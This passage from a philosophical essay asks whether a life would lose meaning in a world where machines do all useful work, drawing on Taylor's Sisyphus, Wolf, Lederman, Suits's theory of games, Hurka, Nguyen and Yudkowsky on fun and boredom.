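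Figures for weekly hours leave out retirement. AIER, an American economic research institute, calculates that British workers around 1930 had about 65.5 of their 112 waking hours a week free. A fifteen-hour week would have given them 97, an increase of 48%, twice the actual increase. But Crafts (2022), in *The 15‐Hour Week*, found that the hours of leisure and home production that people in Britain could expect over a lifetime rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011, rather more than Keynes would have expected. He attributes this to longer lives and much longer retirements. Home production includes chores like cooking and cleaning, so not all of those hours were leisure, in Aristotle's sense or the ordinary one. Still, people seem to have taken much of their free time in retirement rather than during their working years, and Crafts adds that saving for retirement is one reason they don't work only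 fifteen hours a week.

Economists tend to say that people chose more goods over more time because human wants are insatiable and higher wages make each hour off more expensive. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* instead emphasizes that the well-off took most of the gains in productivity after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling, which would mean that many people never had much of a choice. Neither explanation shows whether people would have used the extra time well.

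Keynes imagined people working less because they had enough. If a ticket clerk cut his week to fifteen hours for that reason, his colleagues might still ask him to cover a shift when someone was ill. In a post-instrumental world, nobody would ask him to, whether or not he had enough.

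## Is it a loss not to be needed?

The clerk might miss those calls, and he might be right to miss them if useful people have something that happy and busy people can lack. Being useful to others can't be what makes every life worth living, but it could still be one good among others. Someone who is no longer needed could then have lost a great deal, like a man who goes deaf, even if his life is still well worth living.

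Suppose two women spend most of their time the same way, with friends, a choir and a garden. One is also the only doctor on her island. The other spends the same hours diagnosing patients she knows are simulated. The cases are as difficult as real ones, and she enjoys the work just as much. Many of us would choose the doctor's life for a daughter. As with the real novelist and the woman in the machine, part of the attraction may be moral admiration. But it also seems better for the doctor herself that her skill goes into something that matters. If so, a pleasant and active life could lack something that more pleasure wouldn't provide.

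### Sisyphus and his stones

In the Greek myth, the gods condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and every time he reached the top it rolled back down. The American philosopher Richard Taylor, in *The Meaning of Life*, a chapter of his book *Good and Evil* (1970), took this as a perfect picture of a meaningless existence and asked what would have to change to give it meaning. He thought the trouble was that nothing ever came of the work, not that it was painful or hard, because it would be just as pointless if the stone were a pebble.

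Taylor changed the story of Sisyphus in two ways. In one version, the stones stay at the top of the hill and become part of a beautiful, lasting temple. Sisyphus works as hard as before, but now his work has a point. In the other version, the stone still rolls back, but the gods take pity on him and put a substance in his veins that makes him want only to roll stones, so he forever gets exactly what he wants.

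The Sisyphus who loves his stone is like the bricklayer whose wall a machine cleared away every night, except that Sisyphus doesn't mind. Taylor at first called this Sisyphus's desire irrational and said that his life had gained no meaning at all. By the end of the chapter, he preferred that life to one in which Sisyphus builds a temple. Once the temple is finished, Sisyphus has nothing to do but look at it for eternity, which Taylor called "infinite boredom". Real temples don't last anyway. Taylor described a ruined farmhouse, with a broken crib and a piece of a sled, and thought that the family who built it would be sad to see it. But they had cared about building the house without needing it to last.

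This undervalues the finished temple a little. Sisyphus is bored because he lives forever and has no other interests, whereas a mason who finishes a church at sixty can take up fishing. Taylor also leaves out other people. If people from the valley got married in the temple, Sisyphus could enjoy that as well as the sight of his own work.

Taylor compared people to birds that fly across the globe and back every year. He thought it would be no kindness to cage them with plenty of food, because the flying itself counts for them, not what they get by it. But a caged bird has lost the chance to fly as well as the need. Machines that did all the useful work would take away only the need to work, so if Taylor is right about what counts, people could be like birds that are fed but still free to fly.

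Taylor's view also implies that any activity can make a life meaningful if the person wants to do it enough. He seems to have become less comfortable with this. In a later article, *The Meaning of Life (III)*, he held that only creative lives are meaningful, which would exclude the life of a man who rolls the same stone forever.

### Loving something worth loving

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2007) thinks that the contented Sisyphus still lacks something. On her account, meaning comes from loving things worthy of love and engaging with them positively. She gives the example of staying up all night to sew a butterfly costume for her daughter. She does this out of love, not because morality requires it or because it is good for her, since she would rather sleep. People can love philosophy, the cello or a garden in much the same way.

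So a person has to care about something whose value doesn't depend on her caring about it, and she has to do something about it, such as creating, protecting or honoring it. Sisyphus cares about his stone and is active, but stone rolling isn't worthy of his love. Wolf can imagine the drug working only by making him see something in the stones that isn't there, or by dulling his mind so that he no longer notices how tedious they are. She thinks it may even have left him worse off than when he was miserable.

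On her account, the temple is better, but only if Sisyphus cares about it. She imagines that his stone, without his knowing, scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. He is now extremely useful, but his life seems no more meaningful than before. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of an assembly-line worker who knows his work is valuable but can take no pride in it. On this view, Sisyphus would have the best life if he loved building and the result deserved that love.

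This is fairly good news for a post-instrumental world. Usefulness that a person doesn't care about adds no meaning, and many of the things people love don't depend on their help. A cellist can honor a piece of music by playing it well, even though the music would survive without her. But people would find it harder to protect or promote anything, because machines would do it better. It is also hard to know which of the things people do with a lot of free time would meet Wolf's standard of worth. She thinks that basketball probably passes and that doing crossword puzzles all day doesn't, and it isn't obvious why.

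The woman with the simulated patients is a hard case for the same reason. She may love medicine, which is worthy of love, and she engages with it every day. If her life still lacks something the island doctor's life has, we need to say more precisely what that is.

### Four ways of being useful

People who say they want to be useful may want any of four things, which usually go together: to make a difference that nobody else would have made, to contribute to a good result whether or not someone else would have stepped in, to be valued by particular people, or to achieve something difficult. The last isn't strictly a kind of usefulness, but people who complain of feeling useless often mean that they no longer do anything hard.

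The island doctor contributes, makes a difference, is valued and achieves something difficult, but a person can have some of these without the others. A man who gives a pint of blood that the hospital could easily have got from someone else contributes to saving a patient but makes no difference to whether the patient lives. A baby contributes nothing, but its parents value it enormously. A woman who solves a chess problem that other people solved a century ago has achieved something difficult, but she may have none of the other three.

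Suppose a plant scientist spends six years finding out how a fungus gets into banana roots. She publishes the answer on a Monday, then learns that a machine would have found it on Tuesday. Her work made the answer available only one day sooner. That might save a few fields, but nobody would spend six years to gain one day.

Her contribution is intact, like the nearer lifeguard's, because farmers are using her result to save their plants. Her achievement is intact too, since the problem was as hard as it had seemed on Sunday. Her husband and her students presumably think as well of her as they did before. Her institute may think less of her if it valued her only for her results, and it might not renew her contract.

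*Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* describes two scientists, Andy and Beth, who could each discover a cure for cancer, though there is only enough money to fund one of them. Patients will get the cure whichever of them is funded, but on Wolf's account the one who finds it has a meaningful life. If that is right, being irreplaceable matters less than people tend to think. The scientist who isn't funded might still be bitterly disappointed, because someone with a vocation usually wants to be the person who succeeds. That wish isn't shameful, but it is about oneself rather than the patients.

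The banana scientist loses more if the machine publishes first. If it had found the answer on the previous Friday, and she finished on Monday without having heard, she would have contributed nothing to saving the plants. Wolf discussed a similar case in an earlier essay, "The Meanings of Lives", where a medical breakthrough makes a scientist's life's work useless a few weeks before he would have reached the same result. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) summarizes her conclusion that a meaningful life must be at least somewhat successful, unlike the lives she calls "Bankrupt". Whether the banana scientist is bankrupt seems to depend on her aim. She succeeded if she wanted to understand the fungus, but not if she wanted to save the bananas, because the machine had already found the answer.

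In a post-instrumental world, the machine would always have the answer before she started. She could contribute only if the farmers agreed to wait for her, which they shouldn't do while their plants were dying. Her mistakes wouldn't help either. Murphy (2021) notes in *Meaning and Mistakes in Philosophy and Life* that a scientist who devotes a whole life to a mistake can take comfort in having contributed to scientific progress, but nobody would need her to explore a dead end that a machine had already ruled out.

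So she could still achieve difficult things, and particular people could still value her. But she would have lost the chance to make an important difference or contribute to an important result, which is exactly what the woman with the simulated patients lacks.

### Lederman on discovery and service

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks how bad it would be to no longer be needed. His essay appeared on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog in 2025, and *Life & Letters*, a University of Texas magazine, republished the first part in April 2026. Lederman describes fits of dread at the thought that machines might one day do everyone's work.

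He contrasts this dread with the optimism of people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests that hunter-gatherers might have imagined life without hunting would be meaningless and a well-fed technological society would have no purpose. They would have been wrong, and we may be making the same mistake about our descendants.

The comparison shows that people are poor judges of lives very different from their own. But people who gave up hunting took up farming, and their families went hungry if they farmed badly. They exchanged one kind of needed work for another, so we can learn little from their case about a world in which nobody's work is needed. The hunter may also have been right that something he loved was disappearing, even if his great-grandchildren never missed it. Lederman's own view is close to this.

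Lederman first considers discovery. As a boy he admired the polar explorers, including Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen and was devastated to have come second. If machines reached every new truth first, people could no longer devote their lives to discovery. Lederman has come to think that this wouldn't matter in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, because he was the one who relieved suffering on Earth.

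This seems right about Fleming, but it offers less comfort to a future scientist. The alien's penicillin never reached a human patient, but the machine's would already be available to patients, so a future Fleming would cure nobody. He could still have the joy of working something out and the understanding it brought, both of which Lederman counts as valuable.

Lederman thinks service is different from discovery. He says that work that meets other people's significant needs is good in itself and makes the worker's life go better. He finds the same thought in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, where an engineer protests that there was something good in service, and in the young Karl Marx's notes from 1844. Marx imagined people producing things for one another in a fully human way. When you use what I have made, I enjoy knowing that I have satisfied a human need, and you come to see me as a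 necessary part of yourself. If that is how people realize their nature, the end of needed work would be a catastrophe.

In *On dreading the AI future*, a post on his blog, the philosopher Brian Leiter disagreed with Lederman about Marx. He argued that, for Marx, work is free when people do it because they want to, so it would be fine if machines did all the necessary labor. Leiter worried instead that the rich might keep the benefits. Lederman replied by quoting the passage about needs. Leiter acknowledged it but thought it implausible and of little importance in Marx's later work.

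The passage may be less gloomy than Lederman's use of it suggests, because Marx speaks of another person's "enjoyment or use" of what I make. Suppose a man knits his sister a sweater in a world where she could have a better one for free. She doesn't need it, but he can see that she enjoys wearing it. He has some of what Marx described, but not what the island doctor has, because nobody would be much worse off if he had never learned to knit.

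### Would anyone keep the need?

Lederman agrees that the end of needed work would be a loss, but denies that it would be a loss overall. One of his reasons is that most work isn't much like Fleming's. He mentions Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who cycled to Tibet and back, took up reading philosophy, and in 2021 wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" that became very popular with overworked young Chinese. He also asks what could be more narcissistic than regretting the end of other people's suffering because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

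The last point is even clearer in a family. Suppose a mother has spent nine years nursing her son, who has a lung disease. She can tell from the next room when his breathing changes, and she is rightly proud that no nurse looks after him as well. Then a new drug comes out that would cure him, and she gives it to him that night. If she waited a month so that he would keep needing her, her friends would be horrified, however much the nursing had meant to her. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, quoted in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026), makes a similar point about employment. If jobs were all that mattered, he says, we should smoke more and get more obese, because illness creates jobs.

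This shows that it isn't worth keeping people in serious need for the sake of those who help them, though being needed may still have value. The mother may feel lost for months, and she may be right that something good has gone out of her life. But if she nursed him out of love, in Wolf's sense, she was trying to make him well, and the drug gives her what she was working for.

Illness is an easy case, though, because it is bad for the person who has it. A four-year-old who wants a story isn't suffering, and her father does her no harm by liking it when she asks him. Lederman discusses Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might one day do even this better. A parent who sometimes snaps at a child would then be selfish to get in the way of a machine that never does. Lederman is doubtful, because the needs are small and the value of helping each other may outweigh doing it slightly worse.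 This is plausible for bedtime stories, at least if the child wants her father and not just a good reader, but much less plausible for surgery.

Lederman thinks people could reasonably grieve for needed work without wanting it back. He compares such work to the dialects of Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps. The dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, and one village has a "bread street" lined with chestnut trees, because chestnuts were once such an important food. Young people there no longer speak the dialects. The dialects are still worth grieving for, even though nobody wishes more young people had to stay in the valley and the old people don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

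Lederman also fears, as does the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, that he would understand a superintelligence's projects about as well as a cockroach understands ours. He describes his own research as a backwater, but he understands enough of human science and art to feel that he has a small part in them. Losing this would be a loss even for people who had never contributed much, and the example of the sick child's cure doesn't address this worry. Lederman replies that love, friendship and new works of art would more than make up for the loss. That may be true, but they wouldn't restore what was lost.

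### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation creates an "achievement gap". As Scripter explains their idea, when machines take over tasks in a workplace, workers stop playing a crucial role in producing valuable results and so lose part of what made their work meaningful. For example, a radiologist who used to find tumors might now spend the day approving what a machine has found. Her hospital catches more tumors than before, but she can't take much credit for any of them. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther have added that automation can create "striving gaps", because people like her lose the effort as well as the success.

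However, a machine doesn't take away someone's achievement just by being better. The banana scientist's achievement was still an achievement after the news about Tuesday. The radiologist loses hers because she has stopped doing the difficult part, for the sake of her patients' health. She can still do difficult things in the evening, when no patient will suffer if she fails. For example, she could learn ancient Greek without a translation program, which would be as hard as it ever was.

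Something similar is true of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who retired after losing to a Google program. He said that even if he became number one, there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". But Go had never been useful, and his defeat didn't make it any easier. He seems to have lost the chance to be the best, which is different from being useful or achieving something. Lederman sympathizes with him, but says he has never heard of anyone giving up the high jump because people had invented flying machines.

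People would still seldom get achievement and contribution together. When a result matters a great deal to other people, they will rightly want the machine to produce it, so people would have to achieve things mostly where failure did little harm. That would be a larger loss if Kagan is right that a skill's usefulness can add to its value as an end.

### Can people find the same meaning elsewhere?

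A common answer is that people can find meaning, perhaps better meaning, outside work. Danaher argues that most jobs are bad for the people who do them, and that hobbies and voluntary activities can offer excellence, community and status too. The economist Daniel Susskind suggests that people find meaning in work largely because they spend so much of their lives doing it. If they spent their time on something else, they might find meaning in that.

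Scripter accepts that the connection between work and meaning is contingent in this way, but thinks the answer overlooks how people come to care about things. Suppose self-driving trucks replace a man who has driven long distances for twenty years. He thinks of himself as a trucker, and his habits and friendships formed around the job. Choirs and chess clubs may be excellent sources of meaning, but he may be unable to find any in them. Scripter calls this the "accessibility problem", and it is worse if most other people still have jobs, because his neighbors may regard him as a freeloader and he may come to agree.

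Scripter uses the term "meaning whack" for the sudden loss of a source of meaning, and "meaning wipe" for the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or an occupation. He fears that AI could cause both at once, too fast for people to adapt. He therefore suspects that a universal basic income may be necessary but wouldn't be enough, and he has some sympathy for proposals to slow AI down.

He seems right about the trucker, but it doesn't follow that the trucker's life can't go well again. A widower can't get his first wife's company from anyone else, but a second marriage can be good without replacing the first. Scripter agrees that people can develop new projects and identities, and says only that this takes time and sometimes fails. That is a good reason to help people who lose their work, and maybe to go more slowly. But if the new trucks killed fewer people, every year of delay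 would mean more deaths, and the trucker's need for his job would have to be very strong to justify them.

Scripter limits his argument to the transition, when some people have lost their work and many others still have theirs. It doesn't apply to the trucker's granddaughter, who grows up in a world where nobody drives for a living. She has no old identity to lose, and she may find her grandfather's sadness as puzzling as he would find a hunter's. She would still lack something he had, because strangers once depended on him to bring them food. But people can lack something and still have excellent lives, as many only children do.

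## Games and freely chosen obstacles

The trucker's granddaughter could still drive an old truck over the mountains, even if a machine had already delivered everything people on the other side wanted. She would be choosing a hard way to do something she didn't need to do. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people who make this kind of choice are playing a game, and that nothing else would be worth doing in a world without needs.

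Suits argued for this in *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978), a comic dialogue. Its hero is the Grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ants worked. About to starve, he explains to his disciples why he was right. The book was also a reply to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had used games as his main example of a concept that nobody can define, because card games and ball games resemble each other only as members of a family do. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

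### Climbing a mountain that has a road

Suits's longer definition begins with a goal that people can describe, and reach, without playing. He called this a "prelusory" goal, from the Latin word for a game. A mountain climber, for example, wants to stand on the summit, which other people have reached by bus.

A game also has rules that forbid the most efficient way of reaching the goal. The climber may not take the bus or accept a lift, which makes the summit harder to reach than it has to be. She still looks for the best route that the rules allow.

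Finally, she accepts the rules because she couldn't have the climb without them. If a man's car breaks down at the bottom and he has to walk up to fetch his daughter from the café, he may follow the same path and get just as tired. But he isn't playing a game, because he would accept a lift if anyone offered. Thomas Hurka, in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), gives a similar example of a farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine.

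If the climber secretly takes the bus for the last two miles, she reaches the summit but hasn't climbed the mountain. Suits thought nobody can win a game by breaking its rules, since winning means reaching the goal in the way the rules allow. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) describes how he distinguished cheats, who care about the goal but not the rules, from triflers, who do the reverse. A trifler would keep off the road but wander around looking at flowers, with no intention of reaching the top.

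A mountain guide who dislikes climbing and does it only for the fee is still playing by Suits's definition, because he avoids the road so that there will be a climb. In 1907 the philosopher Hastings Rashdall endorsed a narrower definition of sport that would exclude the guide: overcoming difficulties simply for the sake of overcoming them. Hurka points out that Suits's ideal world would have no professionals, so everyone who played there would meet Rashdall's definition.

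### Why only games would be left

Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, describes the world Suits had in mind. People control its machines by telepathy and get whatever they wish for. New treatments have cured every mental disturbance, and nobody needs a government, because nobody competes for goods. Suits's argument about this world runs roughly like this:

1. People there can have, just by wishing, everything they could get by working.
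2. So nothing is worth doing merely as a means.
3. But people need something to strive for.
4. Striving for something one could have without effort, because one values the striving, is playing a game.
5. So only games are left.
6. The ideal of existence is whatever people would do if they no longer had to do anything.
7. So the ideal of existence is playing games.

Suits supported the fifth step by ruling out the alternatives. Nobody in his Utopia can suffer a wrong, so morality has no work to do. He thought that art would lose its subject, because it is about people's hopes and failures, and that inquiry would end, because people would already know everything. Work could come back only as a game. A character called John Striver decides to build a house by hand because carpentry takes more skill than ordering one by telepathy. William Seeker tries to work out scientific truths that he could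 look up, like someone doing a crossword without turning to the answers. (In Nick Bostrom's terms, both have given themselves artificial purposes.)

Suits also called a world of games logically inevitable. The Marginalian quotes him as saying that prudence means giving up good things only when necessary for something better, and trying to eliminate such sacrifices. He compared it to preventive medicine, which ideally would make itself unnecessary. This may be a good account of what prudent people aim for, but it doesn't show that they will achieve it.

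### Suppers, paintings and proofs

The third and fourth steps are the weakest. Much of what people enjoy isn't striving. When the ferry clerk has supper with his sister on Thursdays, he isn't pursuing a goal by inefficient means. Love can include games, such as flirting, but people don't normally stay faithful to their spouses because it makes life more difficult.

Love is also a problem for the first step. Suits says that once everyone enjoys superb mental health, sexual partners will be as easy to come by as yachts and diamonds. But a perfectly healthy woman may not love the man who loves her. A machine could make her love him only by changing her mind for her, and presumably he doesn't want that. So people in Utopia would still have some wishes that no machine could grant.

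Art and inquiry are harder cases because they involve effort. Whether they are games seems to depend on what the person wants. If a painter just wants a picture of the harbor for her wall, a machine could make one in a second, so she accepts an unnecessary obstacle by using a brush. But if she wants to work out how to show the harbor as she sees it, using the machine wouldn't let her do that any faster. Similarly, Seeker can look up a proof, but he still has to think it through to understand it. The four musicians want to play a piece together, which they can't do by listening to a recording, so the difficult notes are a necessary obstacle.

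A more powerful machine might rewire the cellist's hands and brain overnight. If she practiced anyway, for the sake of practicing, she would be much closer to playing a game. But she might refuse the rewiring because she wanted to learn the piece with her friends, and the machine couldn't give her that either. So it seems people in a world without needs could still strive for things without playing games.

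Another problem, raised by Yorke, is that people born into a world that contains only games would have no choice about playing, and an activity that people have to do isn't a game on Suits's definition. Yorke thinks Suits can answer this because Suits's utopians are free to stop using their machines and go back to work. But if they could turn the machines back on whenever a harvest failed, their farming would look like another game. A simpler answer is that nobody would have to play, because they could have supper or paint the harbor instead.

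### Is it really a house?

Striver seems to be really building a house, not just pretending to, since the roof keeps out rain and he can injure himself with the hammer. Likewise, the climber really climbs her mountain, even though she could take a bus. But Striver doesn't give a home to anyone who would otherwise have lacked one. Hurka makes the same point about farming and medicine in Suits's world. People could follow all the complicated procedures that farmers and doctors use today, but if pressing a button could produce food and cure diseases, they wouldn't be providing anything that people would otherwise have gone without.

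Medicine would change more than carpentry if people practised it only as a game. Nobody minds if Striver takes two years to build his house, but a doctor who wanted to play at medicine would have to use simulated patients. So people could take up some kinds of work as games almost unchanged, while other kinds would no longer involve the people they were meant to help.

Striver may also find it hard to care whether his roof leaks, like the bricklayer whose wall disappeared every night. He could deal with this by adding a rule that he and his family will live in whatever he builds. Then a leak would mean a wet bed. (He should ask his family first.)

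### The Grasshopper's fear

Suits ends the book with the Grasshopper's troubling vision of Utopia, in which the Strivers and Seekers come to feel that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. So they persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they ban the machines. Everyone then forgets that the work was ever a game, and anyone who found out would feel that his whole life had been nothing. Research Outreach's summary of Deborah Vossen's work on Suits calls the two possible fates oblivion and delusion.

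The vision raises a difficulty for Suits's conclusion, though a scene in a dialogue isn't evidence of what people would do. If playing games were the ideal of existence, people who knew they had it shouldn't feel cheated. The Strivers may feel cheated only because they grew up admiring useful work, and their grandchildren might not feel the same way. But it may also be that people, on reflection, want more from life than games, which would mean Suits was wrong about the ideal.

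According to Yorke, Suits thought people should start inventing marvelous games now so that Utopia would have them when it came. Yorke objects that nobody can yet know what such games would be like, so we have no good reason to believe that a life of playing them would be ideal. This is a fair objection to calling games the best thing in life. Games may still be one good thing among others, and the games people already play are some evidence about whether they are.

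### Hurka on difficulty

Hurka holds only this weaker view. He thinks games are good, apart from any pleasure they give, partly because difficult activities are good. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement for most people, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. He attributes these differences largely to difficulty.

He illustrates this with a deliberately artificial way of counting. Each goal a person reaches is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose the climber gets to the summit by crossing a snowfield and then climbing a ridge, and each required two smaller feats. The four smaller feats are worth 1 each, the snowfield and the ridge are worth 3 each, and the summit is worth 7, so the total is 17. Seven unconnected feats would be worth only 7. He would give extra credit for variety and precision,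 which helps explain why golf is a better game than rock, paper, scissors. He admits he isn't sure why people admire brute strength in weightlifting but not the physical feats of a pie-eating contest.

Hurka thinks the climber also does something good by choosing the climb because it is difficult. If other people's happiness is good, it is also good to care about it for its own sake, and likewise, if difficulty is good, it is good to love it. The guide who climbs only for the fee gets the value of the difficulty but not the value of loving it.

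Complexity can't be all that matters. A tax return may involve as many connected steps as a climb, but few people would want it to have more. Hurka could reply that taxpayers miss half the value because they don't love the difficulty. But on his view they would still gain something from completing a harder form, which is hard to believe.

His account improves on Aristotle's in one respect. Climbing is a process in Aristotle's sense, and Aristotle assumed that the goal of a process must be better than the process itself. But standing on a summit is worth very little to someone who came by bus, so most of the value of the climber's day must come from the climb.

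In the reply published with Hurka's paper, Tasioulas argues against Hurka that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. Children chasing each other around a garden achieve almost nothing, and it seems odd to think that running in a more complicated pattern would make their afternoon much better. *Games and the Good Life* argues that both goods count. This seems the most sensible position, since tournament chess players and people playing charades at Christmas may want quite different things.

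### Playing to win and playing for the struggle

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two reasons for playing. An "achievement player" tries to win because she wants to win, while a "striving player" temporarily takes on the aim of winning because she wants the struggle. Nguyen uses the example of Twister, a party game in which players put their hands and feet on colored spots until somebody falls over. The fall is the fun part, but it's only funny if the players were trying to stay up.

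Suppose two brothers play chess every Sunday, and one discovers an opening that beats the other every time. If he cares only about winning, he will keep using it. If he is a striving player, he may drop it because it makes the afternoon less enjoyable, but he still tries as hard as he can to win once they sit down.

The distinction also changes how we might judge a failure. If cloud turns the climber back just below the summit, on Hurka's count she loses the summit's 7 units and keeps 10 of 17. But if she climbs for the struggle, she has had nearly everything she came for. She will probably still be disappointed, because a real struggle requires her to care about reaching the top for a few hours.

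Striving players have less to fear from machines. A machine that could reach the top faster wouldn't give them the climb, and people still play chess and Go although machines beat them. But striving play also counts against the idea that life could consist only of games. Suits himself noticed that a person's reason for playing a game isn't part of the game. The brothers try for checkmate because they like the struggle and each other's company, but the rules of chess set neither as a goal.

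Nguyen thinks Hurka understates the value of games. Difficulty is common, and if games were good only because they were difficult, any equally difficult useful activity would be better, according to the notes on Nguyen's book in Moontower Meta's *Agency as Art*. Nguyen looks instead for something games are especially good at providing. A game's designer decides what players will try to do and what abilities they will have, so players can try ways of acting they might never have discovered themselves, as when a timid accountant spends an evening bluffing ruthlessly.

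Nguyen also thinks that games can be beautiful to play. Hurka has argued that games have far less aesthetic value than the traditional arts, so people who choose them over paintings and novels must be getting the value of achievement. In *Defending Games*, Nguyen replies that the arts, such as Emily Dickinson's poems, are also difficult to appreciate. If he is right, difficulty alone can't explain why someone would choose chess over poetry.

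### Games or enhancement?

On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher describes Suits's world as one where all obstacles are artificial and nothing of value depends on success. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he still prefers a future of this sort to what he calls a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with machines or enhance themselves so they can keep solving important problems.

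He grants that the cyborg utopia has attractions, because people would keep more of their current role. But they might also remain stuck in the competition that makes work so unpleasant, and they would rely on technology that may be a long way off and could undermine things they now value about being human. In a "virtual utopia", they would give up trying to be useful and turn to games and similar pursuits, through which they could still develop skills, make friends and treat each other well. The term "virtual" also covers activities that don't involve computers, such as a chess club in a church hall.

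With enough enhancement, the banana scientist might beat the machine to her discovery and make an important difference again. That is the best thing about the cyborg utopia, but it might not last. Enhanced people would presumably finish the useful work sooner, which would leave them in the same position as Suits's utopians.

Enhancement could be worthwhile for other reasons, though. It might let people understand discoveries that would otherwise be as far beyond them as ours are beyond a cockroach, or play games that nobody can play now. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky says it seems obvious that the Culture's citizens should grow into Minds themselves over time, and he doesn't say they should do it to be useful. Danaher's objections apply mainly to people who enhance themselves to keep up with machines, and less to people who do it out of curiosity.

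### Are games too trivial?

*Grasshopper Theology*, a Christian discussion of Suits, claims that games matter only because their players say they do. This is roughly true of the goals of games, since nobody would care whether a ball went into a hole if golfers didn't, but some of the value of games doesn't depend on what players say. Players can't make rock, paper, scissors as rich as chess by declaring that it is, and a friendship that began at a chess club is real whatever anyone says about chess.

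Yudkowsky complains that the Culture's incredibly complicated games aren't "things with enduring consequences, woven into the story of your life". This is a good objection to games that leave nothing changed when the players stop, but many games have lasting consequences for their players. A climber may lose two fingers to frostbite and marry the man who got her down the mountain. Two brothers who played chess every Sunday may find in old age that those games are most of what they remember about each other.

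Games can also have consequences for other people, but that isn't always an improvement. In Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, a bored champion from the Culture travels to an empire that uses a vast board game to decide who gets power, including who becomes emperor. The game matters so much there only because a cruel government has made people's lives depend on it. It seems better for a game's consequences to fall mainly on people who chose to play.

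One part of the charge still holds. Hurka says Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than Tiger Woods or Garry Kasparov, because he did something just as difficult that also freed people from oppression. Hurka accepts that a perfect world would lack this good, but he thinks it could still be better on balance than any world that had it. I think he is right on both points. He cites Moore, who noted that the best possible world couldn't contain compassion for real pain, and nobody would want to bring back the pain for the sake of the compassion.

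Suits admitted that supreme dedication to a game may offend nearly everyone's moral sense. It does if a man plays golf while his daughter is ill and needs him. In Suits's Utopia the daughter would be well, but she might still want her father to spend time with her.

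## Challenge, novelty and boredom in a very long life

A golfer who neglects nobody by playing may still get tired of golf after thirty years, and in a post-instrumental world he might have three hundred more years to fill. Many of Yudkowsky's laws of fun are about this kind of problem, which people could have even with good company and excellent games.

### Making the game easier

Yudkowsky imagines machines taking over all the work, so that people spend their days playing computer games. The games take effort, so somebody writes a program that plays the hard parts. It would be simpler to make the games easier, and the easiest possible game is a screen that shows the words "YOU WIN" forever, which would satisfy only people who play just to win.

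*31 Laws of Fun* advises people who design utopias to replace drudgery with better challenges instead of trying to eliminate effort. A novelist may be glad of a machine that corrects her typing, because it leaves her more time to work out why her last chapter fails. If the machine also fixed the chapter, it would take away the work she wanted to do.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for problems that hurt people. If an alien offered to sell a cure for cancer for thirty dollars, someone who had spent twenty years working on one should buy it. But curing cancer can't occupy people forever, because one day somebody will succeed. He thinks that in the long run people need goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach. Learning the cello is one such goal because nobody ever finishes, although many cellists get bored with it.

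### Tigers and potato chips

In *Sensual Experience* (2008), Yudkowsky compares running from a tiger on a computer screen with running from a real one. The real chase engages much more of the brain. Movement fills the runner's whole field of vision, and she feels the wind on her skin, the strain in her legs and, through her sense of balance, her own motion. Yudkowsky considers the screen real too, but he argues that human brains evolved for running around outdoors, so office work leaves large parts of them with little to do. He says he loves programming but misses the wind on his face.

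People could fix this by living more as their ancestors did, or by changing their brains so that new activities involved them as fully as the old ones did. Yudkowsky describes a paralyzed patient who learned to control a computer cursor through a connection to his brain. At first he tried to move his arm, and the cursor jerked around. Later he simply moved the cursor, as he would once have moved a finger, and said it didn't feel like anything. People might learn to use new limbs and senses in a similar way.

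Chess players enjoy themselves while sitting still for hours, so a good activity doesn't have to use the whole body. Strong sensations can keep people doing things that have little else to offer. For example, Yudkowsky guesses that somebody has eaten 162,329 potato chips, a number he took from a novel about a man who makes table legs.

### Peer's workshop

Peer, a character in Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, lives as a simulation inside a computer. He has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. A program called his exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has already spent sixty-seven years studying the human brain, written more than three hundred comic operas, and proved important new results in group theory, a branch of algebra. Each absorbed him completely at the time.

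In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying, mainly because he thinks that making table legs is an unworthy use of a human mind and that the latest leg taught Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the others. He also takes Egan to imply that Peer has run out of better things to do. A reader who knew the book objected that the exoself picks Peer's passions at random, and the table legs just happened to come after the mathematics. If this reader is right, Peer's case is little evidence about whether fun runs out, but it does show what life might be like for someone who could never get bored.

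We can't object that nobody needs Peer's table legs, because nobody needed the operas either. Repetition can't be the whole problem, since woodturners in the English beech woods once made chair legs by the thousand, and some of them presumably had good lives. But they also argued about prices, noticed the weather and went home to their families. Another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that even Peer might learn something if he found creatures in the wood that his theory of table legs hadn't predicted. That would improve his day, but he isn't carving in the hope of finding them.

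### Measuring interest in bits

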